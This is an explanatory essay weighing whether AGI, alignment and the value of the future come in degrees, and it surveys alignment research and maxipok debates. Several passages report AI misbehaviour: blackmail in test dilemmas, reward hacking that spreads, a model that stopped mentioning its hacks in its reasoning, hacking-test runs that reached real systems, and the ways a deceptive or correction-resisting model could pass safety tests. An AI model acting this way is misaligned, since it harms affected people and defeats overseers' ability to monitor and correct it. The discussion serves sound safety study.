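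Treating abilities as independent overstates this gap. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found many AI abilities rising together as training computation increased. If every ability crossed the human level in the same month, AGI would be an excellent trigger. This is the best remaining defence of the line, but abilities that rise together can still reach the human level at different times. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten scores went up, while memory storage stayed at zero. Publishing all ten scores for each new model would show whether the gaps are closing.

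The danger also depends on who is using the AI. A criminal can supply whatever the AI lacks, such as memory or hands, so its strongest ability determines the danger. An AI trying to take over by itself has no such help, so its weakest necessary ability may hold it back. Yudkowsky was originally concerned with this second case, where generality still matters a good deal. The word "general" is much less useful to someone planning against misuse, or against runaway AI research inside a company. For example, research at Anthropic sped up with models that still had poor research judgement.

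Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, reject AGI as a trigger for a different reason. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they ask why it wouldn't be obvious that someone had built AGI if it is so momentous. They argue that AGI marks no abrupt change in AI's capabilities or effects, and that a company's declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event" for businesses, policymakers or safety.

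Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the September 2026 declaration, since Brockman's words obliged nobody to do anything. But a different threshold did affect the same launch. Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. One can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the word and still think that some thresholds call for immediate action.

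### A contract that depended on the word

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. According to *Why there is no AGI*, by the blogger natlikethat, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that it had achieved AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that the two companies considered AGI to be AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit can be measured, unlike general intelligence, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

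The board's right to decide was also a problem, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* describes how the companies added an independent panel of experts in October 2025 to verify any declaration. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and the process hadn't changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, under which Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032 and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman said in September that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

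Two companies with ample money and legal expertise thus gave up on the term "AGI" and used calendar dates. Dates work well for dividing revenue, because both sides mainly need to know what they will get. But they can't replace AGI in a safety rule, because nobody can know in advance when a model will become dangerous. A safety rule has to list specific abilities instead, as with the cybersecurity threshold that Astra reached.

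### One name for everything

The US government has gone in the opposite direction. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the president's science adviser had until 28 November to draft a legal definition. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, existing legal definitions stay the same for now.

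Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. Trump defended the new term as "much more accurate" and added that the technology might sometimes be "too super".

Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond the best humans, but under the order, a spam filter at the tax office also counts as "Super Intelligence". A citizen who reads that an agency has adopted Super Intelligence therefore learns nothing about what the software can do. The order also complicates the debate over the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because members of Congress may now use the same word for the AI they want to prohibit and for the program that sorts their mail. Legg and his colleagues coined "AGI" for a similar reason, because "artificial intelligence" had come to cover spam filters.

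## Is alignment a matter of degree?

Like "AGI", the word "aligned" covers very different systems. Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves, in how many kinds of situation, and how much harm it does, and all of these come in degrees. Whether the model is deliberately deceiving its developers may be closer to a yes-or-no question. If the model is deceiving them, they can't assume the other measurements are accurate. The harm from a small flaw also depends on whether people can still correct the system once they notice the flaw.

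### One missing value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. For example, a species that shared every other human value but was hardly bored by repetition might find its single best experience and replay it forever with slightly different pixels. He has also compared the problem to dialling a phone number, where getting nine out of ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

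How much value is lost when an AI leaves out one thing people care about depends on how values combine. Suppose people care about ten goods, and an AI divides 100 units of resources equally among the goods it values. If the goods' contributions add up, and each contributes the square root of the amount supplied, then each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. If the goods multiply instead, and total value is the geometric mean of the ten amounts, then the total is zero when any one good is missing, however much there is of the others.

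| What the AI values | Share of the best possible outcome if goods add | Share if goods multiply |
|---|---|---|
| All ten goods | 100% | 100% |
| All ten, plus something worthless | 95% | 91% |
| Nine of the ten | 95% | 0% |

The phone number belongs in the last column. *On the fragility of values* is closer to the middle row. It argues that an AI that maximises human values plus something unrelated could still run a good world, provided that human needs take few resources to meet. On this view, specifying human values is the fragile step, and the values are fairly robust once specified.

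The middle row is too optimistic if each further unit of the worthless thing is worth as much to the AI as the last. Suppose each unit spent on it is worth 0.5 to the AI, and the values of the human goods are added together. The AI then gives each human good one unit, because a second would be worth less to it than 0.5, and spends the other 90 units on the worthless thing. People get 32% of the best possible outcome. If the AI controls 10,000 units, it still gives each good one unit, and people get 3%. People lose a larger share of the best possible outcome to the same flaw as the AI's power grows, so Yudkowsky's argument is about very powerful optimisers and doesn't imply that a slightly flawed chatbot is useless.

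One objection in the same discussion is that a thing can be plentiful even if nobody is trying to maximise it. For example, people today don't try to produce carbon dioxide, but they produce a lot of it. An AI might likewise produce some things humans value as a side effect. But people could rely on this only until the AI found a more efficient way to achieve its goals that didn't produce those things.

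### Correcting an imperfect AI

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that people can't fix the AI's goals once it is powerful. Christiano hopes to avoid that situation with a corrigible AI, one that helps its overseers notice its mistakes and stay informed and in control.

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's argument that an AI only has to be close enough to corrigible, because it will then help to preserve and improve that property. He calls this a broad basin of attraction, like a valley in which a ball rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. He reasons that agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their preferences, so if an AI has picked up a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences, its successors will probably inherit the distortion and may add to it. But a corrigible AI prefers successors that share the overseer's actual preferences,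 even if it doesn't fully share them itself, because it knows the overseer would want its approximation to improve.

But a basin of attraction has an edge, so alignment can be a matter of degree and still have only two long-run outcomes. Suppose we could measure how far an AI's aims are from what its overseers want, and the AI accepts correction only when that distance is below 20. Each round of correction halves the distance, and each round of new training then adds 1. An AI that starts at 19 moves to 10.5, then 6.25, then 4.1, and settles near 2. An AI that starts at 21 resists correction, so it moves to 22, then 23, and keeps getting further away.

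Nobody knows where the edge is for real systems, or whether training reliably lands inside it. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper, points out that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further updates, because an AI that wants something slightly wrong will get less of it if people fix the mistake. It proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible version without making the AI worse at its job. The method uses the AI's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without sacrificing anything, and is meant to leave the AI nothing to gain by actually preventing them. Developers would still have to get a real model to adopt the converted goal.

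Corrigibility is also hard to detect from outside, because a model that only pretends to welcome correction would look the same. The basin could be wide in some directions and narrow in others, so an AI might welcome corrections to its factual beliefs but resist limits on its influence. Even a perfectly corrigible AI is only as good as its overseers. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* therefore asks whether human values have a basin of their own, or whether people could drift toward terrible values with a loyal AI helping them.

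### One failure or a hundred

If a model fails once in every 10,000 uses and people use it a million times a month, it will fail about 100 times in the first month. If a typical failure is a deleted file, the developer can study all 100 failures and fix their causes. If those fixes halve the failure rate every month, there will be 50 failures in the second month, 25 in the third and fewer than one in the eighth, and the total will never exceed 200.

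Suppose a single failure would be irreversible. A model that fails once in a million uses is a hundred times more reliable than one that fails once in ten thousand, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through a million uses without a failure. If failures are independent and happen at rate *p*, the chance of none in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small.

| Failure rate | Average failures in a million uses | Chance of none |
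|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 99% |

A developer who wanted to be 95% sure of reaching the bottom row would need about 300 million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is impossible if the failure is a takeover that no AI in a test is in a position to attempt.

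Failures may not be independent. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so an unusual situation that triggers a flaw could make thousands of copies fail on the same day after years without a failure.

Failure rates also depend heavily on what people count. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them in about 141,000 transcripts, or one per 47,000. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe, which puts the rate for the four incidents at one per 120 million.

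The figure was very different when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

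All three rates can be correct at once. The rate of one in 120 million is so low largely because the model had little opportunity to break into anything in most of those transcripts. For someone deciding whether to let a model run hacking tests, the relevant rate is one in five.

### How far misbehaviour spreads

A rate measured in one setting is less useful when behaviour there is linked to behaviour elsewhere, and Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that it often is. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user.

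They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did on the same questions. In a comparison run, the training code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a security class. That model gave almost no misaligned answers. So flawed code alone didn't cause the change, and the first model had apparently learned something more general about what kind of assistant it was.

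A model that gives bad answers 20% of the time still gives acceptable ones 80% of the time, so this is weaker support than it first appears for Yudkowsky's view that a small error can ruin everything. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as "broad (yet uneven)" across questions. They used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict how well aligned its answers to the same questions would be afterward. They also tried different learning schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no strong example.

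Misalignment can appear suddenly even though the result is a matter of degree. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports an abrupt internal change during the training of smaller models, with a matching change in behaviour. A developer who tests only at the start and end of training would miss the abrupt change, but one who tests often might catch it. The damage can also be easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reports that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. That result favours Christiano, at least for models that don't resist retraining.

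Misbehaviour can also spread from minor cases to serious ones. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained GPT-4.1 to reward hack, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, on tasks where this caused only minor harm. Successful reward hacking on tasks with serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. In a second experiment, training on tasks with no oversight raised successful hacking on tasks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so we can't tell how far the behaviour would spread in practice. But a company that tolerates small cheats because each does little harm is probably also training its model to cheat in more harmful ways.

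### Which training carries over

Good behaviour can spread too, though some training spreads it much better than other training. Anthropic had earlier tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe the AI, which has read emails that reveal his affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses these dilemmas to compare ways of training Claude Sonnet 4. It averages the results of three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training data in tokens, which are short pieces of text.

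| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly bad, given that every example showed the AI resisting a temptation very like the ones in the tests. The training in the last row looked least like the tests, because the users faced the dilemmas and the AI only gave advice, but it worked as well as 28 times as much data of the other kind. The quality of that advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's models should behave and why, and without that step the rate was 19%.

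The last two models had about the same score, but the one trained on advice was better aligned in a separate automated audit of many other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas like the ones in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in the broader way. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on the test makes misalignment harder to detect without much reducing it.

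The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, few of which were related to blackmail. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After the training on documents, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed than when asked "what do you think?"

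So the breadth of good behaviour is also graded, and developers can increase it. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages that. Nor do they treat Opus 4.5's score of 0% as a guarantee. (A model that misbehaves 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row.)

### Consistent errors and random ones

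Two models that fail equally often may fail for different reasons. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues divide an AI's errors into bias, the part that stays the same when the AI repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They call the share of error from variance the AI's incoherence. Errors would be mostly bias in a model with a consistent wrong aim and mostly variance in one that is just muddled.

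Consistent errors add up. Suppose one model always misses its target by 5 units in the same direction, while another misses by 5 in a random direction. Both have an average squared error of 25, so that score doesn't distinguish them. After 10,000 decisions, the first model is 50,000 units off, while the second is typically about 500 off. A takeover would require an AI to make a long series of choices that all lead the same way, which is much easier for the first kind of model.

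In the tasks Hägele and colleagues studied, models' failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, but not all. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That is moderately reassuring about current models, but less so about the rare case that Yudkowsky fears. Incoherence is measured as a share of all errors, so a model that makes thousands of random mistakes could look incoherent on average even if it also had one consistent aim that it seldom had a chance to act on. AI is also improving fastest on long tasks, and a model has to become more consistent to complete them.

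### A score that improved for the wrong reason

Google published an example of a misleading measurement in October 2026. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less common in that reasoning. Anyone who tracked only this number would have thought the model was cheating much less.

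But signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the unmentioned ones, which are the hardest to notice, increased about fourfold, from 112 to about 459.

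In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty is why it stopped mentioning them in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites this episode as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This model learned to leave certain words out because training rewarded it for doing so. That made it harder to supervise, even if it wasn't plotting anything, and a stronger model could learn the same habit with more at stake. Developers may also be slow to discover such problems. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability didn't exist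 yet.

Google could discover the problem because it had two measurements that moved in opposite directions. If it had combined them into one alignment score, the changes might have cancelled out.

### Low risk, for now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses graded categories throughout its assessment of the company's models. It distinguishes misalignment the company knows about from misalignment it may have missed, "pervasive" flaws from those that appear only in certain contexts, and reversible threats from irreversible ones.

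The company rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". It supports this with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones, but it says each one makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these may not be, because a model good at hiding its aims could pass the current tests, and an earlier model could have done the same.

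*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, which included examples that made the company's monitoring look weaker than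 the public evidence did.

The risk of catastrophe can rise even if alignment stays the same. Suppose a catastrophe requires a severely misaligned model, enough ability to cause one, and safeguards that fail. If the chances of these are, hypothetically, 10%, 1% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.05%. If the next model is just as well aligned but far more capable, and the chance that it has enough ability rises to 50%, the overall risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%.

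METR had given similar reasons a year earlier. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because those models had limited capabilities. This reason stops applying as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

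### Is the model deceiving its developers?

Developers can count how often a model flatters users or deletes a file. But a model that is hiding an aim controls when it fails, so its test results may mostly reflect the behavior it selects for people to see.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is deceptive in this sense. An honest model has a 90% chance of passing the safety tests, since it may fail by accident, while a perfect deceiver always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive rises from 5% to 5.5%. If a deceiver would fail half the time, a pass would instead lower the chance to 2.8%. So passing is evidence that a model is honest only if deceivers make mistakes that the tests can catch, as Barak expects them to.

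One might object that deception comes in degrees too. A model can lie in one conversation in a hundred, or only in certain circumstances. Betley and colleagues trained a version of their model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared, and its broader misalignment also stayed hidden without that phrase.

Testing tends to remove the intermediate cases, however. Suppose developers run 50 independent tests and reject any model that gives itself away even once. A deceiver that slips up in one test in ten has a 0.5% chance of passing, while one that slips up in one test in a thousand has a 95% chance. The models that pass will therefore mostly be either honest or very good at deception. Models vary in how often they lie, but whether a released model has a hidden plan may be close to a yes-or-no question. Current models are incoherent, which is a reason to think that none of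 them could keep up such a plan for long. METR relied on this kind of limitation.

Even after a failure, a hidden aim can be hard to tell from an honest mistake. In Anthropic's four hacking incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that this fault best explained the incidents and that they weren't evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked the statement back. A faulty setup can't explain the nine runs in the British test, because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access. But a model that goes too far in pursuing its assigned task is still very different from one that has been waiting for a chance to pursue something else.

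Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so other scientists can judge it. Publishing more would mostly make existing estimates of ordinary misbehaviour more precise, but to measure deception, researchers first need tests that a model can't pass just by knowing what the testers hope to see.

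## Is the value of the future all or nothing?

Because the worst outcome would be permanent, developers want to know whether an AI is hiding a plan. Many people who work on AI risk treat avoiding a permanent disaster as the only goal that matters for the long run. That makes sense if futures without such a disaster are all about equally good. If they vary a lot, people should also try to influence which one they get, and might sometimes accept a slightly higher risk of disaster in exchange for a better future.

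### Maxipok and its condition

Nick Bostrom's maxipok is the principle that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A permanent global dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe, and so would a takeover by a misaligned AI that conserved humans the way people conserve giant pandas. Such a catastrophe could also build up from many smaller harms.

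In a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If many plausible scenarios lie in between, the concept is less useful and people need a more complicated calculation.

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this condition Dichotomy. It means that possible futures cluster around either almost no value or some very high value, with little in between, and that no action can move the outcome outside those clusters. MacAskill and Assadi agree with Bostrom that the distant future matters enormously, but they argue against Dichotomy.

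### When reducing the risk makes things worse

Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid it. If a future with a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value of the future is *P* times *K*. MacAskill and Assadi compare an action x with a baseline b, in which somebody simply wastes the time or money. The gain from the action is PxKx − PbKb, which they split into two parts:

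(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The two parts are the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

In the paper's main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. With Kb set at 1, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. The world government therefore does more harm than good, but Maxipok still recommends it.

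The result depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

| Extinction risk without the world government | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 5% | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 20% | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.15 |

Maxipok gives the wrong answer only in the top row, where the risk is smaller than the side effect. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone would therefore rarely go wrong by following it.

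If Dichotomy were true and the good cluster were very narrow, the example couldn't arise, because no good future could be 5% worse than another. But even a narrow cluster wouldn't by itself justify maxipok. Suppose all good futures are within 1% of one another. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points gains about 0.001, while improving every good future by half a percent gains up to five times as much. MacAskill and Assadi therefore also grant maxipok's defenders the assumption that people can make a meaningful difference to the probability of catastrophe.

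### Would good societies converge?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%, while worse ones would drift towards zero. Dichotomy would also hold if every surviving society ended up in the same mediocre state, since their futures would be about equally good.

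One answer is the case of an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments that could change his plans. Cultural evolution could push societies towards a single form, but people who understood that pressure could coordinate to resist it.

A more careful argument for convergence relies on wealth. People get less and less from spending more on themselves, whereas each unit they spend on helping others may do about as much good as the last. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 1,000 ln *x* + *y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on good causes. Once *x* reaches 1,000, they get more satisfaction from donating another unit than from spending it on themselves. They would give away 9% of a budget of 1,100 and 99.9% of a budget of one million. In a rich enough future, even people who care only a little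 about morality would devote nearly all their resources to it.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps. The desire to be the richest person can be satisfied in someone who is far enough ahead, but if many people have it, they can compete forever. And people who spend everything on their moral beliefs may have the wrong beliefs, and could, for example, fill the universe with temples to their god.

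One reader replied that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right should converge as they share what they know. However, that wouldn't apply to people with more specific aims. A group that wants to help chickens and a group that wants to help cows can agree on all the facts and still want different things.

The wealth argument is at least partly testable, because it predicts that people give away a rising share of their income as they get richer. But even a clear rise would not show whether they were giving to the right causes.

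### Is there a limit to how good things can get?

The second defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit and most decent futures come close to it. One way to set such a limit is to make value a function of total wellbeing that levels off, such as the hyperbolic tangent. In suitable units, a total of 1 is then worth 76% of the maximum and a total of 3 is worth 99.5%, so a hundredfold increase from 3 to 300 adds only about 0.5% of the maximum.

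Common sense gives this view some support. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of a hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoiled Earth. Intuitively, no future is so good that it would be worth giving up this society for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

But the limit has to fall within a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, many surviving futures will fall far short of it. If it is too low, the world is already close to it, and protecting the long-term future would gain little.

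A limit on total value also makes the right decision today depend on how happy ancient societies were, or whether there are happy aliens. If the universe already contains a great deal of wellbeing, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range a smooth curve relating wellbeing to value is nearly straight. Believing in the limit should then make little difference to how someone acts.

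Suffering raises a further problem, because there doesn't seem to be a limit to how bad it can get. Imagine a future in which the whole solar system supports beings in agony. A new technology might end the agony painlessly, but might instead increase it tenfold. It seems reasonable to use the technology only if the chance of making things worse is below 10%, which implies that ten times as much agony is ten times as bad.

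If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, bad futures can range from slightly bad to horrific, so they don't form a cluster. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so if a happy Earth is nearly as good as things can get, a universe full of suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as that Earth is good. Anyone who gives such a future more than a one in 10²² chance would have to conclude that human survival is bad on average. That would be a reason to promote extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

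One reader thought this worry was exaggerated because beings who would rather die could usually end their lives. He made an exception for suffering that somebody creates deliberately as a threat. But the chance of such suffering would have to be astronomically small for the argument to hold, and beings in such a future might well have no way to end their lives.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

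The third defence, which doesn't need convergence or a limit, is that some best use of matter and energy might produce vastly more value than almost anything else people are likely to do. MacAskill and Assadi call this use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation would then either fill the universe with valorium or achieve almost nothing by comparison. As in Yudkowsky's idea that value is fragile, a future that looks pleasant could still miss nearly all the possible value.

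In its precise form, the claim is that uses of resources that are good but well short of the best produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as the best. The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't establish this, because people who want something don't arrange matter at random. Almost every arrangement of matter also fails to be a working car, but General Motors still makes cars.

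The evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Both could be true if the big differences are between kinds of experience. Holding a newborn child may be many times better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

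MacAskill and Assadi suggest a choice that tests people's intuitions about how good experiences can get. One option is ten years in which every moment is as good as the best they have ever had. The other is three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the first option doesn't think the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times better than the best they have had.

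That may only show how little people can imagine. An animal can die within minutes, and nothing else that happens in so short a time can improve its chances of reproducing as much as death reduces them. Selection pressure for extreme pain was therefore stronger than for extreme joy, and other kinds of mind could have much higher peaks of joy. Theories that value things besides pleasure are even harder to test. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether valorium exists, but think Dichotomy probably fails even if it does.

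### Divided resources and uncertainty

Their reason is that different groups may control different parts of the universe. If groups that make valorium hold 30% of the resources and everyone else produces nothing of value, the future is still worth about 30% of the maximum, which is well outside both clusters. People can therefore improve the future a little by slightly increasing the share that goes to groups with better values.

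A reader objected that dividing resources among many groups could make the future more predictable. Suppose each group has an independent 50% chance of using its resources well. With ten equal groups, the share of resources used well typically varies by about 16 percentage points, but with ten thousand it varies by half a point. Surviving futures would then be about equally good, much as Dichotomy requires. This argument holds only if nothing influences all the groups at once. If they all relied on AI systems from the same few companies, the values of those systems could shift the average.

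The other general objection is that nobody should be confident about any of this. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the view that every future is worth either 0% or 100% of the maximum, and a 50% chance to the view that futures are spread evenly across that range. They should expect a 40% chance of a future worth between 10% and 90%, so from their point of view Dichotomy is false.

MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick. If far more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, it could dominate the calculation even for someone who considers it unlikely. But the same reasoning gives even more weight to more extreme theories. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a theory on which the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than ordinary ones, 1% to one on which it is 100,000 times better, and 0.1% to one on which it is ten billion times better. These contribute 100, 1,000 and ten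 million to the average, so the least likely theory determines the answer. One can always add a still more extreme theory that would determine the answer instead, so this method is a poor basis for maxipok.

### Would smaller changes last?

Maxipok could still hold without Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. The reforms and dynastic struggles of Old Kingdom Egypt hardly matter now, and today's politics may matter just as little in five thousand years.

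MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a different rule, which is to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would satisfy it, so the rule gives no reason to work on alignment.

They also expect some changes to last. They think the lock-in of some values, institutions or distribution of power is at least as likely this century as extinction, and they suggest two ways it could happen. Somebody could give an AGI the job of enforcing a constitution, and the AGI could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check that its goals hadn't changed. Or groups could settle different star systems, which are easy to defend because of the distances between them, so the first division of space might be permanent.

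A short-lived advantage could then have permanent effects. A dictator who secures ten years in power might use them to secure twenty more, and AGI might arrive during those twenty.

Ancient institutions faded partly because the people who enforced them died and their successors wanted other things. An AI that can restore its original goals from a backup removes that cause of change. One reader doubted that it removes every cause, since an AI that keeps learning may come to understand its instructions differently. Still, permanent lock-in doesn't have to be certain to matter. In the world government example, the 5% loss would outweigh the gain in safety if it had more than a one in five chance of lasting.

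### Can a rule of thumb be false?

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, raised a different kind of objection. He thinks it is a mistake to call maxipok false, because Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, and we should judge a rule of thumb by how often it is good advice compared with other rules.

MacAskill and Assadi test the much stricter claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at preventing catastrophe. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible impact overall might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Cotton-Barratt said he might not have endorsed this claim even when he broadly accepted maxipok. One counterexample is enough to refute it, but people giving up a rule of thumb need a better one to replace it. Bostrom made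 a similar point in 2013, when he warned that one can keep weakening a principle until it is almost certainly correct but amounts only to "do what is best."

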